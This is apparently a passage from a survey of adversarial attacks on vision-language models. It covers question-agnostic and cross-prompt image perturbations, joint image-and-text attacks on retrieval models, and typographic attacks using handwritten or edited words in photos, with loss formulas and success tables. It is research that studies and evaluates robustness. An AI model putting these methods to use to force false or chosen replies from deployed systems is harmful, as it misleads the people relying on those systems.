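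3. Add a little random noise to the picture, and compute its features with the same ten questions.
4. For each question, compute the mean squared error between the clean and altered features, and add up the ten errors.
5. Take a step of projected gradient descent that increases this sum within a budget of 8/255, recompute the altered features, and continue for 20 steps.

For one question, with $q$ for the clean features and $q'$ for the altered ones, the error is

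$$L_{\text{QAVA}}=\frac{1}{32\times768}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{j=1}^{768}\big(q_{ij}-q'_{ij}\big)^2$$

The questions don't have to suit the picture, because the attack uses neither the language model nor a correct answer. "What breed is the dog?" has no correct answer for a photograph of a kitchen, but the Q-Former still produces features from the two together, and the attack only has to change those features. The table compares this loss with an end-to-end loss on InstructBLIP's answers. All scores are for the same 1,600 test questions.

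| Loss | Questions used in the attack | Overall | Yes or no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 78.0% | 94.3% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| Answers | 1 random | 62.8% | 85.7% | 60.1% | 45.2% |
| Answers | 25 random | 54.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 33.7% |
| Answers | all 50 test questions | 42.4% | 71.1% | 50.6% | 17.6% |
| Q-Former features | 1 random | 45.7% | 75.6% | 46.3% | 21.7% |
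| Q-Former features | 10 random | 44.9% | 73.8% | 43.3% | 22.1% |
| Q-Former features | all 50 test questions | 44.4% | 73.8% | 44.0% | 21.1% |

Knowing the test questions mattered a great deal when the attack targeted InstructBLIP's answers, but made almost no difference when it targeted the Q-Former's features. Against the features, one random question did nearly as much damage as all 50. Questions that another model had written for each picture lowered the score to 43.3%, close to the result with random ones. QAVA with ten random questions took 387 seconds and the end-to-end attack on all 50 took 7,788, though part of that difference comes from using fewer questions. QAVA also needed about 80% less graphics memory because it never ran the language model.

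VizWiz is a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Each picture has only one question, which allows a direct comparison between attacks made with and without knowing the question. Attacking without knowing it was almost as effective. Accuracy fell from 33.1% on clean images to 10.5% after an end-to-end attack on the actual question, and to 10.7% after QAVA with ten random questions from VQAv2.

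The damage also extended to captioning. Zhang and colleagues attacked pictures using random questions, then asked InstructBLIP for a short caption of each. Its CIDEr score fell from 160.5 to 16.9 with the feature loss, but only to 71.4 with the end-to-end loss.

### Why a new question meets the same damage

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explanation for why irrelevant questions work so well. The order of processing suggests one. If $h$ stands for LLaVA's encoder and projector, which run before any text has an effect, and $D$ for the language model, then

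$$M(x,t)=D\big(h(x),\,t\big)$$

The question $t$ doesn't affect $h$. Suppose an attacker finds a perturbation $\delta$ that gives the picture exactly the same vectors as another picture $x'$, so that $h(x+\delta)=h(x')$. Then $M(x+\delta,t)=M(x',t)$ for every $t$, and the model answers every question, however worded, as if it had received $x'$. Zini and colleagues try to produce this kind of match with their embedding attack, though real attacks achieve it only approximately.

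InstructBLIP differs because its Q-Former $Q$ receives the question as well as the output of the vision encoder $f$:

$$M(x,t)=D\big(Q(f(x),\,t),\,t\big)$$

The encoder's output $f(x)$ doesn't depend on the question, but the Q-Former can extract different information from it for each question. A perturbation that corrupts what the Q-Former extracts for one question may therefore miss what it extracts for another. If the attack corrupts $f(x)$ broadly enough, the Q-Former can extract only corrupted information, whatever the question.

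BLIP-2 makes a useful comparison, since its Q-Former doesn't receive the user's question. These are the scores for two pairs of models with the same language model:

| Model | Clean images | Answers attacked, 25 random questions | Features attacked, 10 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XL | 62.1% | 29.4% | 32.3% |
| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XL | 74.5% | 49.8% | 34.3% |
| BLIP-2, FlanT5-XXL | 62.1% | 29.1% | 26.9% |
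| InstructBLIP, FlanT5-XXL | 73.0% | 48.6% | 34.3% |

Under the end-to-end attack, both versions of InstructBLIP kept about 67% of their clean score and both versions of BLIP-2 kept about 47%. This would fit a question-conditioned Q-Former making it harder for damage to carry over from random questions, although the models also differ in training. The advantage disappeared under the feature attack, where the InstructBLIP versions kept 46% and 47% and the BLIP-2 versions kept 52% and 43%. Giving the Q-Former the question seems to hinder the end-to-end attack but not the feature attack, which targets the Q-Former's output directly.

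Perturbations computed on BLIP-2 support this reading. Images computed on one version of BLIP-2, with the language model OPT-2.7B, lowered InstructBLIP's score with Vicuna-7B to 44.9%, the same as images computed on InstructBLIP itself. BLIP-2's Q-Former does not use the question, so the ten sampled questions should have had no influence on these perturbations. However, the two models share a vision encoder, and their Q-Formers are closely related. Changing the encoder gave much more protection than changing the question. On LLaVA-1.5, which has a different encoder, perturbations from four versions of InstructBLIP lowered the score from 78.3% to between 63.9% and 68.8%, even with two techniques that improve transfer.

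Llama 3.2 Vision uses a different design, in which additional layers in the language model draw on the encoder's output as the model processes the text. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on this model and on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, using part of VQAv2. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly when larger perturbations were allowed. Fox and colleagues suggest that architecture and training may both matter. Llama 3.2 Vision could also have lost less accuracy because it relies less on the image, so the result is weak evidence that the additional layers protect it.

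### Forcing one reply to every prompt

QAVA is designed to cause any wrong answer. Luo and colleagues had the harder goal of creating one image that makes a model give the same chosen reply, such as "unknown", to every prompt. They counted an attack as successful only if the output matched the chosen text exactly.

Averaging the loss over more prompts soon stopped helping. Beyond about ten prompts, the success rate rose only slightly. Their Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA, therefore alters the prompts during optimisation. It adds a second perturbation $\delta_t$ to the vectors that represent the prompt's words. With $T$ for the chosen reply, the objective is

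$$\min_{\delta}\max_{\delta_t}\;L\big(M(x+\delta,\;t+\delta_t),\,T\big)$$

In CroPA, the image perturbation lowers the loss, which makes the chosen reply more probable, while the prompt perturbation $\delta_t$ raises the loss. At each step, the attacker draws one of ten prompts and updates the image. Every few steps, the attacker also updates $\delta_t$, so the image must keep working against prompts that are increasingly optimized to prevent the chosen reply. The attacker discards $\delta_t$ at the end and tests the image with ordinary prompts, so CroPA is still an image-only attack.

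These are the success rates for "unknown" on OpenFlamingo, with a budget of 16/255. General questions could be asked about any picture, and specific ones are VQAv2 questions about the particular picture.

| Attack | General questions | Specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| Ten fixed prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
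| CroPA | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

Questions about the picture gave the least protection, with 98% receiving the reply "unknown". Captioning instructions gave the most, perhaps because the model's prior strongly favours a full sentence over a single word. The target reply also mattered, as CroPA's average success rate was 87% for "metaphor" and 55% for "not sure", although "not sure" is a more natural answer.

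Luo and colleagues attribute CroPA's advantage to its wider coverage of possible prompts. The nearest real word to every altered word vector was still the original word, so the attack explored points between words that no written prompt could reach. Adding two example images that the attacker had not prepared for to the prompt lowered the average success rate for "unknown" only from 74% to 70%.

*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the attack and confirmed the main claims, but found it much weaker on classification and captioning than on question answering. Attacking 50 images also took over six hours on a large graphics processor. The paper raised the success rate by choosing a better starting point. An image generator draws a picture of the chosen reply, and the attack begins by moving the encoder's output for the attacked image towards its output for the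 drawing.

### Making the image resemble a false description

CroPA can still leave traces of the original picture in the model's reply. When the chosen reply was "poison", one attacked image made BLIP-2 write "the horse is eating the poison". Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such traces by attacking the model's predictions at positions before the reply as well as the reply itself (*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens*).

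A language model computes a probability for the next token at every position of its input, including those that hold image vectors. For an attacked picture of a cat, the predictions at the image positions often still favour "cat" even when the final reply is "dog". Yang and colleagues therefore combined three losses:

$$L=0.36\,L_{\text{image}}+0.24\,L_{\text{text}}+0.40\,L_{\text{reply}}$$

The image loss makes "dog" probable at the image positions. The text loss makes "this image shows a dog" probable at the text positions, which hold placeholder characters during the attack. The reply loss is the usual one. Yang and colleagues got the idea from a test in which they typed "This image show dog" before the prompt, and BLIP-2 gave the false answer in 74% of cases. The attack tries to produce the same effect by changing only the pixels.

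Averaged over 21 chosen replies, with a budget of 16/255, the method outperformed CroPA on all three models:

| Model | One prompt | Several fixed prompts | CroPA | Token injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 37.0% | 47.1% | 67.5% | 83.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.3% | 38.6% | 40.5% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.9% | 26.3% | 33.9% | 59.1% |

On BLIP-2, the image loss alone gave 48.7% and the text loss alone gave 44.7%, so the gain came from combining them. In this model, the image positions come before the prompt and the language model processes the sequence from left to right, so the predictions at those positions stay the same whatever the user asks.

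The results for LLaVA also show a limit of the structural argument. Its image vectors don't depend on the question, yet attacks optimised for one prompt transferred to others far less often than on InstructBLIP, whose Q-Former does receive the question. The same corrupted vectors need not produce the same false reply, because the language model uses them differently for each question. LLaVA also passes 576 image vectors to the language model, compared with InstructBLIP's 32, which may leave more room for a perturbation that works for only one prompt. To overcome this, an attacker has to optimise for many prompts, which raised success on LLaVA from 4.9% to 59.1%.

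### One perturbation for many images

These attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. Luo and colleagues found that CroPA's success rate was near zero when both the prompt and the picture changed. *CroPA++*, a later extension, also lists poor generalisation across images as a weakness of such attacks. To make a universal perturbation, an attacker must average over images as well as questions.

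*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, AAAI 2026) presents such an attack. It repeats a small textured patch across the whole image and uses 70,000 queries to estimate gradients from the model's outputs. The full method also alters the prompt's vectors, so the main results don't test clean text. One comparison removes the text attack, but its scores measure how similar LLaVA's output is to "I am sorry" (1 means the same meaning), not how often the attack succeeds.

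| Prompts | Clean image | Image attack only | Image and text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.310 | 0.756 | 0.835 |
| Captioning | 0.420 | 0.752 | 0.896 |
| General questions | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.854 |
| Specific questions | 0.495 | 0.829 | 0.903 |

The low score in the third row probably reflects this version of the attack rather than a clean general question's ability to defeat universal perturbations, because two rival methods that altered only the image scored 0.804 and 0.774 on the same prompts. However, on LLaVA, the full method exceeds the better rival by exactly 0.050 on every task and data set, and that rival exceeds the other by exactly 0.030. Independent measurements would rarely differ by such constant amounts. Fang and colleagues also give the perturbation budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how much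 a clean question helps.

*LAMP* (2026) applies universal perturbations to tasks with several images, and reports success rates of 70.2% and 69.2% against two defences. A perturbation can evidently work on unseen images, but the QAVA experiments are better evidence about unseen questions.

### Differences between types of question

Under QAVA with ten random questions, InstructBLIP kept 78% of its clean score on yes-or-no questions, 62% on questions about numbers and 33% on the rest. The attack wasn't aimed at one object, so these differences are unlikely to arise only because some questions concern another part of the picture, which was one explanation for uneven damage in the previous section.

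Guessing probably accounts for much of it. If InstructBLIP scored 50% on yes-or-no questions without the image, then $(73.8-50)/(94.3-50)$, or about 54%, of the image's contribution would survive the attack. If it scored 65% because one answer was more common, only 30% would survive. On the remaining questions, a score of just 22% without the image would mean that nothing survived. Zhang and colleagues did not test InstructBLIP without images, so the true shares are unknown. On VizWiz, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 81.7% to 59.0%, which is not far above chance.

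The success of targeted attacks varies with the question, because the question affects which false replies are plausible. Token injection made BLIP-2 reply "cat" to every classification prompt but to only 84% of questions. "Cat" is a natural answer to "What is in this image?" but an odd one to "Are there any bicycles?". Images optimised for a single prompt produced "yes" for 39% of questions and "unknown" for 7%, partly because the model would often have answered "yes" anyway. A clean question can therefore make a particular false answer harder to force, but an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can choose one that fits. Rewording the question also gives a defender limited protection, because it does not change the corrupted image vectors in models such as LLaVA.

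## Comparing image-only, text-only and joint attacks

An experiment that leaves the text clean can't show how much worse the damage would have been if the attacker had altered the text too. Some researchers have measured this by attacking the image alone, the text alone, and then both. If $S_{\text{image}}$ and $S_{\text{both}}$ are the success rates of the image-only and joint attacks, the gain from also attacking the text is

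$$G=S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{image}}$$

A large gain suggests that the clean text had been keeping some outputs correct, but $G$ also includes errors that the altered text would cause even with a clean image. A small gain is also ambiguous, because the image attack may have left few correct outputs to spoil, or the text attack may have been weak.

### Ranking an attacked image against clean captions

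Most of these comparisons use image-text retrieval, where an attack succeeds if the human-written caption that the model ranks first belongs to a different picture. (The caption scores that Cui and colleagues reported are different, since they compared the model's own captions with human ones.)

A dual encoder such as CLIP ranks captions only by their cosine similarity to the image. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the vector (0.80, 0.60), its caption has (0.60, 0.80), and a caption about a boat has (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product. The dog caption scores $0.80\times0.60+0.60\times0.80=0.96$ and the boat caption scores 0.80. If an attacker moves the image vector to (0.96, 0.28), the dog caption scores 0.80 and the boat caption 0.96, so the ranking flips although neither caption has changed.

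The fused models ALBEF and TCL have separate image and text encoders, followed by a multimodal encoder that processes both outputs together. They share this architecture but have different training objectives. Both use cosine similarity to shortlist captions and the multimodal encoder to rank the shortlist. The model therefore processes the image together with a clean caption before producing the final score, which might give the caption more opportunity to limit the attack's effect.

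### Co-Attack and changes that cancel

In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) compared the three kinds of attack on both designs. They changed the image by up to 2/255 in ten steps of projected gradient descent. They changed at most one word per caption using BERT-Attack, which replaces words with substitutes suggested by a language model.

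The simplest joint attack runs these two attacks separately. One moves the image vector as far as possible from its original position, and the other does the same to the caption vector. The changes can cancel because neither attack accounts for the other. In the example above, a replaced word might move the dog caption to (0.96, 0.28), the same position as the attacked image. Their similarity would then be 1.00, and the dog caption would rank first again. If the word moved the caption the other way, to (0.28, 0.96), the similarity would fall to 0.54.

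Zhang and colleagues' Co-Attack coordinates the changes. It alters the text first, because words are discrete and an attacker can only try one replacement after another. The image can change in small steps, so it is easier to fit the image to the altered text than the reverse. For CLIP, the image step is

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)+3\,D\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t')\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two vectors are and $t'$ is the altered caption. The first term moves the image away from its original vector, and the second moves it away from the altered caption. For fused models, Co-Attack applies the same idea to the multimodal encoder's output. Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the shifts caused by the image and by the text in that output. With separate attacks it ranged from 0 to 180 degrees, and with Co-Attack it was mostly below 90, so the two shifts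 reinforced each other.

These are the success rates for finding the right caption on Flickr30K, a set of photographs with five captions each:

| Model | Text only | Image only | Both, separately | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (fused) | 7.7% | 60.0% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
| CLIP (dual encoder) | 19.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |

Altering the image accounted for most of the attacks' effect on both models. Adding the separate text attack gained 5.7 points on ALBEF and 7.8 on CLIP. Co-Attack's larger gains of 10.6 and 17.6 points came from both the changed word and a better image attack, so they overstate how much the clean captions had protected the models.

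On visual entailment, adding a separate text attack to an image attack lowered the success rate. In this task, the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. An image-only attack on ALBEF succeeded in 77.3% of cases, separate attacks on both inputs in 70.6%, and Co-Attack in 79.3%. In one example, the altered image alone changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", and adding the altered text changed it back. A drop like this reflects poor coordination between the two attacks and doesn't mean that clean text makes a model more vulnerable.

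In entailment, a text attack can also be counted as a success when the model's answer is correct. If "a man rides a horse" becomes "a man rides a bicycle", the picture contradicts the new sentence, so the model should change its answer. Likewise, a caption should drop in the ranking if its new word makes it false. BERT-Attack is designed to choose replacements that preserve the meaning, but replacements that change it inflate both the text-only success rate and the gain from adding a text attack to an image attack.

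### Several captions for one image

Co-Attack is much less effective on models other than the one used to compute it. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traced about half of these failures to the fact that several captions can describe the same picture. Pushing a photograph away from "a dog runs along a beach" may leave it close to "a brown animal near the sea". On ALBEF, 80.6% of Co-Attack's images no longer matched any of their own captions. On TCL, 50.5% of those images matched a caption that the attack had not used. Having several correct captions therefore protects the output to some extent, because the attacker has to defeat all of them.

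Their Set-level Guidance Attack, or SGA, uses about five captions per image and has three steps:

1. In each caption, replace one word so that the caption moves away from the clean image.
2. Alter the image so that it moves away from all the altered captions at once. To avoid a perturbation that works at only one size, do this for five resized copies, from half to one and a half times the original.
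3. Return to the original caption and choose the word replacement that moves it furthest from the altered image.

With $s$ for cosine similarity, $R_k$ for resizing to scale $k$ and $t'_i$ for the altered captions, the second step is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\,s\big(R_k(x+\delta),\,t'_i\big)$$

On TCL, SGA reduced the share of images that matched another of their captions from 50.5% to 28.9%. Its joint success rate was 45.4%, compared with 15.2% for Co-Attack under the same limits of 2/255 for the image and one word for the text. The order of the steps had little effect, and an extra round of image and text changes doubled the computation but improved the results only slightly. The benefit evidently comes from using several captions to guide the changes to the image.

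Changing the text twice may weaken an attack. In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026), SGA succeeded 74.7% of the time when it avoided repeated text changes, compared with 64.9% when it did not. But the same restriction slightly lowered the success rate of one of the two other attacks tested, from 53.5% to 52.6%.

### White-box and transferred attacks

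Lu and colleagues also split Co-Attack's success by input, which allows a fairer comparison because the image attack is of the same kind throughout. To interpret their results, it helps to ask how many of the outputs that survived the image attack failed once the text changed too:

$$h=\frac{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{image}}}{100\%-S_{\text{image}}}$$

If $h$ is well above the text-only success rate, the clean text helped the model more than usual when the image was under attack. If the two are about equal, the altered word did about as much damage as it does with a clean image. This comparison is only a rough guide because it assumes that every image attack that succeeded alone also succeeds in the joint attack. The table gives attack success rates on Flickr30K, where the model's task is to find the right caption for an image. CLIP-ViT's image encoder is a transformer, and CLIP-CNN's is a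 convolutional network, an older design.

| Attack computed on | Model attacked | Image only | Text only | Both | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | ALBEF | 75.5% | 9.2% | 77.2% | 7% |
| CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT | 87.7% | 28.3% | 93.3% | 45% |
| ALBEF | TCL | 4.6% | 9.4% | 15.2% | 11% |
| CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | 7.7% | 29.9% | 32.5% | 27% |

The first two rows show white-box attacks. On ALBEF, the gain was 1.7 points and $h$ was slightly below the text-only rate, so we see no sign that clean captions weakened the image attack. On CLIP-ViT, $h$ was well above the text-only rate, which suggests that clean captions helped some images survive. But so few survived that this protection amounted to at most 5.5 points. ALBEF's multimodal encoder, which gives the caption an earlier influence, evidently provided no extra protection here.

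Most of Co-Attack's advantage also seems to come from its images. In Lu and colleagues' tests on CLIP-ViT, an image-only attack computed without a caption succeeded 70.9% of the time, compared with 87.7% for Co-Attack's images. An attacker who can guess the caption but can't change it may therefore still be able to use it to compute a more effective image.

The gain is much larger for the transfer attacks in the last two rows, at 10.6 and 24.9 points. But $h$ is close to the text-only rate in both rows, so the altered words did about as much damage as they would have with clean images. The larger gain therefore does not mean that clean text is especially valuable against transferred images. The image attacks failed mainly because the perturbations did not transfer to the other model. Altered words transfer better, since every model receives the same words. Words chosen on ALBEF even succeeded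 more often on CLIP-ViT, at 21.0%, than on ALBEF itself.

The transferred attacks were also mild. When transferred from ALBEF to TCL, the joint attack kept every correct caption out of first place in 15.2% of cases but out of the top ten in only 1.5%. The white-box attack on ALBEF kept every correct caption out of the top ten in 58.4% of cases.

Newer joint attacks transfer much better. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) reports an ALBEF-to-TCL success rate 14.75 points higher than SGA's. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), attacks computed on ALBEF succeeded 63.7% of the time on TCL and 52.5% on CLIP-ViT. These figures combine image and text changes, so they don't measure how well the altered images alone would work against clean captions.

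Captioning isolates the effect of the image, because there is no caption to alter. Lu and colleagues gave BLIP adversarial images that they had computed on ALBEF for retrieval. BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 133.3 to 125.5 with Co-Attack's images and to 116.0 with SGA's, far less than in the white-box attacks on captioning. The change of task may partly explain the smaller drop. According to *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), retrieval compares the image and text as wholes, while captioning needs finer visual detail, so a perturbation that disrupts retrieval may not disrupt captioning.

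All these models have ordinary image encoders. Adversarially trained CLIP encoders resist small image changes better, so clean text could protect more outputs in models that use them.

### From a pre-trained model to its fine-tuned versions

Companies often fine-tune a public model, meaning they continue training it on their own data. The attacker then has the weights of the original but not of the version in use. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with four models on tasks that combine images and text. It computes the perturbations on the public model and queries the fine-tuned one to check whether its answer has changed.

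VLATTACK's image attack reduces the cosine similarity between the internal vectors of the clean and altered images at every layer of the public model, in both the image encoder and the layers that combine image and text. It therefore needs neither a correct answer nor the fine-tuned model's output layer. VLATTACK tries this image attack first. If the answer doesn't change, it restores the clean image and tries replacing words with BERT-Attack. If that also fails, it combines the two attacks, updating the image for one altered text after another.

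| Model | Task | Image only | Text only | VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | VQAv2 questions | 65.2% | 17.2% | 78.1% |
| BLIP | VQAv2 questions | 25.0% | 21.0% | 48.8% |
| UniTAB | VQAv2 questions | 48.4% | 14.2% | 62.2% |
| OFA | VQAv2 questions | 54.1% | 10.2% | 78.8% |
| BLIP | Statements about two photographs | 27.2% | 33.1% | 52.7% |
| UniTAB | Finding a described object | 89.7% | 13.7% | 93.5% |

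VLATTACK stops as soon as anything works, so the last column includes cases in which it changed only the image or only the text. On ViLT, the text-only attack's 17.2% success rate could therefore account for the entire 12.9-point gain. The OFA results are clearer, because the image-only and text-only attacks would together reach only 64.3% even if they never succeeded on the same question, but VLATTACK reached 78.8%. On at least 14.5% of the questions, then, only the combined attack succeeded. For these questions, the clean text does seem to have helped against the altered image, though the combined stage also had more attempts because it checked the fine-tuned model's answer after each update.

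The table also shows how much the result depends on the quality of the joint attack. When Yin and colleagues ran Co-Attack on ViLT, it succeeded on 35.1% of VQAv2 questions, little more than half the rate of their own image-only attack. On BLIP it succeeded on 14.2%, below the text-only rate. Co-Attack's gain over their image-only attack would therefore be large and negative.

All these rates count any changed answer, even if it is still right. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 650 of ViLT's answers against the original pictures and questions. After VLATTACK, the workers rated 287 answers (44%) definitely wrong and 307 (47%) definitely correct. After SSP, an older image-only attack, they rated 179 (28%) definitely wrong. The automatic success rates were 78.1% for VLATTACK and 50.4% for SSP. The difference between the two attacks was therefore about 17 points by human judgement,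 compared with 28 by the automatic measure, and part of that difference comes from VLATTACK's better image attack.

### Newer joint attacks

*Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no weights or feedback from the target model. It relies on a surrogate model, trained so that its vector for an image and question is close to its vector for the correct answer. The attack pushes those vectors apart by changing both the image, within a pixel budget of 8/255, and the question. To change the question, it optimises a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each position, then samples a new question from those probabilities. Penalties discourage questions that are unnatural or differ in meaning from the original.

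On VQAv2, the attack succeeded for 94.3% of questions on ViLT, 91.0% on BLIP and 80.4% on GIT, another model that generates text from images. On statements about pairs of photographs, the success rates were 73.3%, 58.5% and 54.5%. ViLT may have been the easiest target because its design is similar to the surrogate's.

These are high rates for a transfer attack, but Ramesh Babu and colleagues didn't test the attack with any part removed, so we can't tell how often the altered images would have succeeded with clean questions. Comparing the 94.3% on ViLT with the 65.2% for Yin and colleagues' image-only attack doesn't answer this, because the two use different image attacks. The comparison figures are also unreliable. Most match Yin and colleagues' published results to two decimal places, although Ramesh Babu and colleagues describe a new random sample of 1,000 examples. The figures they list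 for earlier attacks on GIT are the ones Yin and colleagues reported for OFA, and one pair comes from a different task, visual entailment.

The universal attack by Fang and colleagues does have an ablation. These are the similarity scores for LLaVA's replies, with "I am sorry" as the target, averaged over the four kinds of prompt:

| Attack | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.424 |
| Text only | 0.681 |
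| Image only | 0.693 |
| Both, without coordination | 0.793 |
| Both, with coordination | 0.872 |

The full attack scores 0.179 higher than the image-only version, but this gain can come entirely from the altered text's own effect, so it isn't strong evidence that a clean prompt limits the damage. The text attack alone raises the score by 0.257, almost as much as the image attack's 0.269. If the two effects simply added up, the joint score would be 0.950, higher than the one reported.

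This text attack is also stronger than anything a person could type, because it alters the prompt's vectors without replacing any words. An attacker would need access to the model's internal input, but Fang and colleagues describe one who can only send queries. The gain also depends on which image attack is used for comparison. It falls from 0.179 to 0.050 against the better of the two rival image-only methods, and the 0.050 is doubtful because it repeats exactly across tasks.

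## Attacks that place misleading words in the image

The joint attacks in the previous section need access to the text stream. An attacker without that access can still put false words in the image, for example by sticking a note that reads "taxi" next to a clock. This is called a typographic attack, and it is image-only because the text stream stays clean, even though the false evidence is text.

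The attacker needs only a pen, not access to the model's gradients. People can see the words but may take them for an ordinary note or sign. The attack depends on the model's ability to read. Users want this ability, so removing it would make the model less useful, whereas removing its sensitivity to tiny pixel changes would not.

In the additive formula of Barua and colleagues, words written in an image count towards the visual evidence $e_V$. But such words can be as explicit as a passage in the text input, and in the study's experiments, passages usually supplied stronger evidence than pictures did. A few written words may therefore support a false answer more strongly than a picture alone usually does.

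### From CLIP to generative models

Goh and colleagues showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that a misleading written label could make CLIP classify a picture by the label instead of the object. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against these attacks, credits them with the original finding. CLIP's vision encoder had learned in training both to recognise objects and to read. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues give the example of a cat that CLIP labels a goose when the word "Goose" is placed across the picture. The written word moves the image vector towards the label "goose", much as a real goose would. Clean labels can't prevent this, just as they can't prevent a pixel attack on CLIP.

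Researchers then tested these attacks on generative models. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) varied the font, colour, opacity and position of the words. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) had a vision-language model write misleading text to suit each picture, so the attacker no longer had to think of a plausible false word. Both groups added the words digitally, so neither showed whether handwriting in a real scene would work as well.

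### Handwritten notes in real photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of real objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the photographs on different phones, and the set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each photograph has two edited copies. One covers the writing with the note's colour, and the other puts the word back in a printed font. Any difference in accuracy between the two copies must therefore come from the word.

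For CLIP and similar dual encoders, the text input was two labels, one for the object and one for the word written in the image. Accuracy across 99 such models fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the word was handwritten and 36 when it was printed. Generative models chose between the same two answers, listed in the prompt as (a) and (b). The table gives results for some of the generative models and for the CLIP encoder that the LLaVA models use.

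| Model | No word | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

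A model that ignored the picture would score about 50% on this test. GPT-4o kept 95% of the accuracy that the image added above that baseline, while LLaVA-1.6 with 13 billion parameters kept 16% and Gemma 3 with 12 billion kept 4%. CLIP scored well below the baseline, so the word led it to the wrong label rather than just distracting it.

Some encoders' scores did not fall when the misleading word was added. One version of ViT-B-32, trained on relatively little data, scored 89.2% without the word and 90.8% with it, while a version trained on a much larger collection fell from 98.5% to 74.7%. The first version had probably not learned to read well enough for the word to affect it. It was also worse at recognising objects, so limiting the training data would be a poor defence.

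### Whether the encoder or the language model is at fault

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that generative models inherit the weakness from their vision encoders. Cheng and colleagues had attributed it to the way these models combine image and text, and considered the encoders sound. The LLaVA results give some support to Cheng and colleagues' view. All the LLaVA models tested use the same encoder, which on its own picks the right label for only a third of the handwritten images. Yet the largest model answers correctly 85% of the time, so the encoder's output must still contain enough information to identify the object.

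An experiment with a different encoder supports the same conclusion. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on an encoder whose score fell only 25 points when images contained handwritten notes, compared with 65 for the usual encoder. The new model still scored lower than the original on the handwritten images, at 45.5% compared with 54.7%. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from a better encoder, because the new model was also worse on images without a word (89.7% compared with 97.2%) and the researchers did not tune its training. But it shows that an encoder's score on two labels poorly predicts how the finished model performs.

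Larger language models usually did better, but the models differ in more than size. LLaVA's 34-billion-parameter version uses the language model Yi, while the 13-billion version uses Vicuna. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0% on the handwritten images, lower than the 34-billion LLaVA.

### False place names

The sticky notes offered no real evidence about the question, so a model could safely ignore them. In *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the latitude and longitude of the place in a photograph, a task in which writing is often the best clue. They used an AI image editor to make four altered versions of each of 5,111 photographs. One version removes selected words, such as those on street signs and shopfronts. The other three replace them with words that suit the region, unrelated words, or a conflicting location, usually a real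 place on another continent. With the originals, the set has 25,555 images.

The researchers tested 20 models from seven companies. A prediction $d$ kilometres from the true location scores $e^{-0.005d}$, which is 100% for an exact answer, 50% at about 139 kilometres and under 1% at 1,000. The first column of results below gives the average across all 20 models.

| Words in the image | 20 models | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-4o | Claude-Haiku-4.5 |
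|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1% | 63.9% | 47.0% | 27.5% |
| Suited to the region | 44.4% | 56.6% | 43.2% | 26.8% |
| Removed | 37.7% | 49.2% | 37.8% | 20.7% |
| Unrelated | 30.7% | 45.2% | 27.9% | 12.9% |
| Conflicting place | 29.9% | 43.8% | 28.1% | 12.8% |

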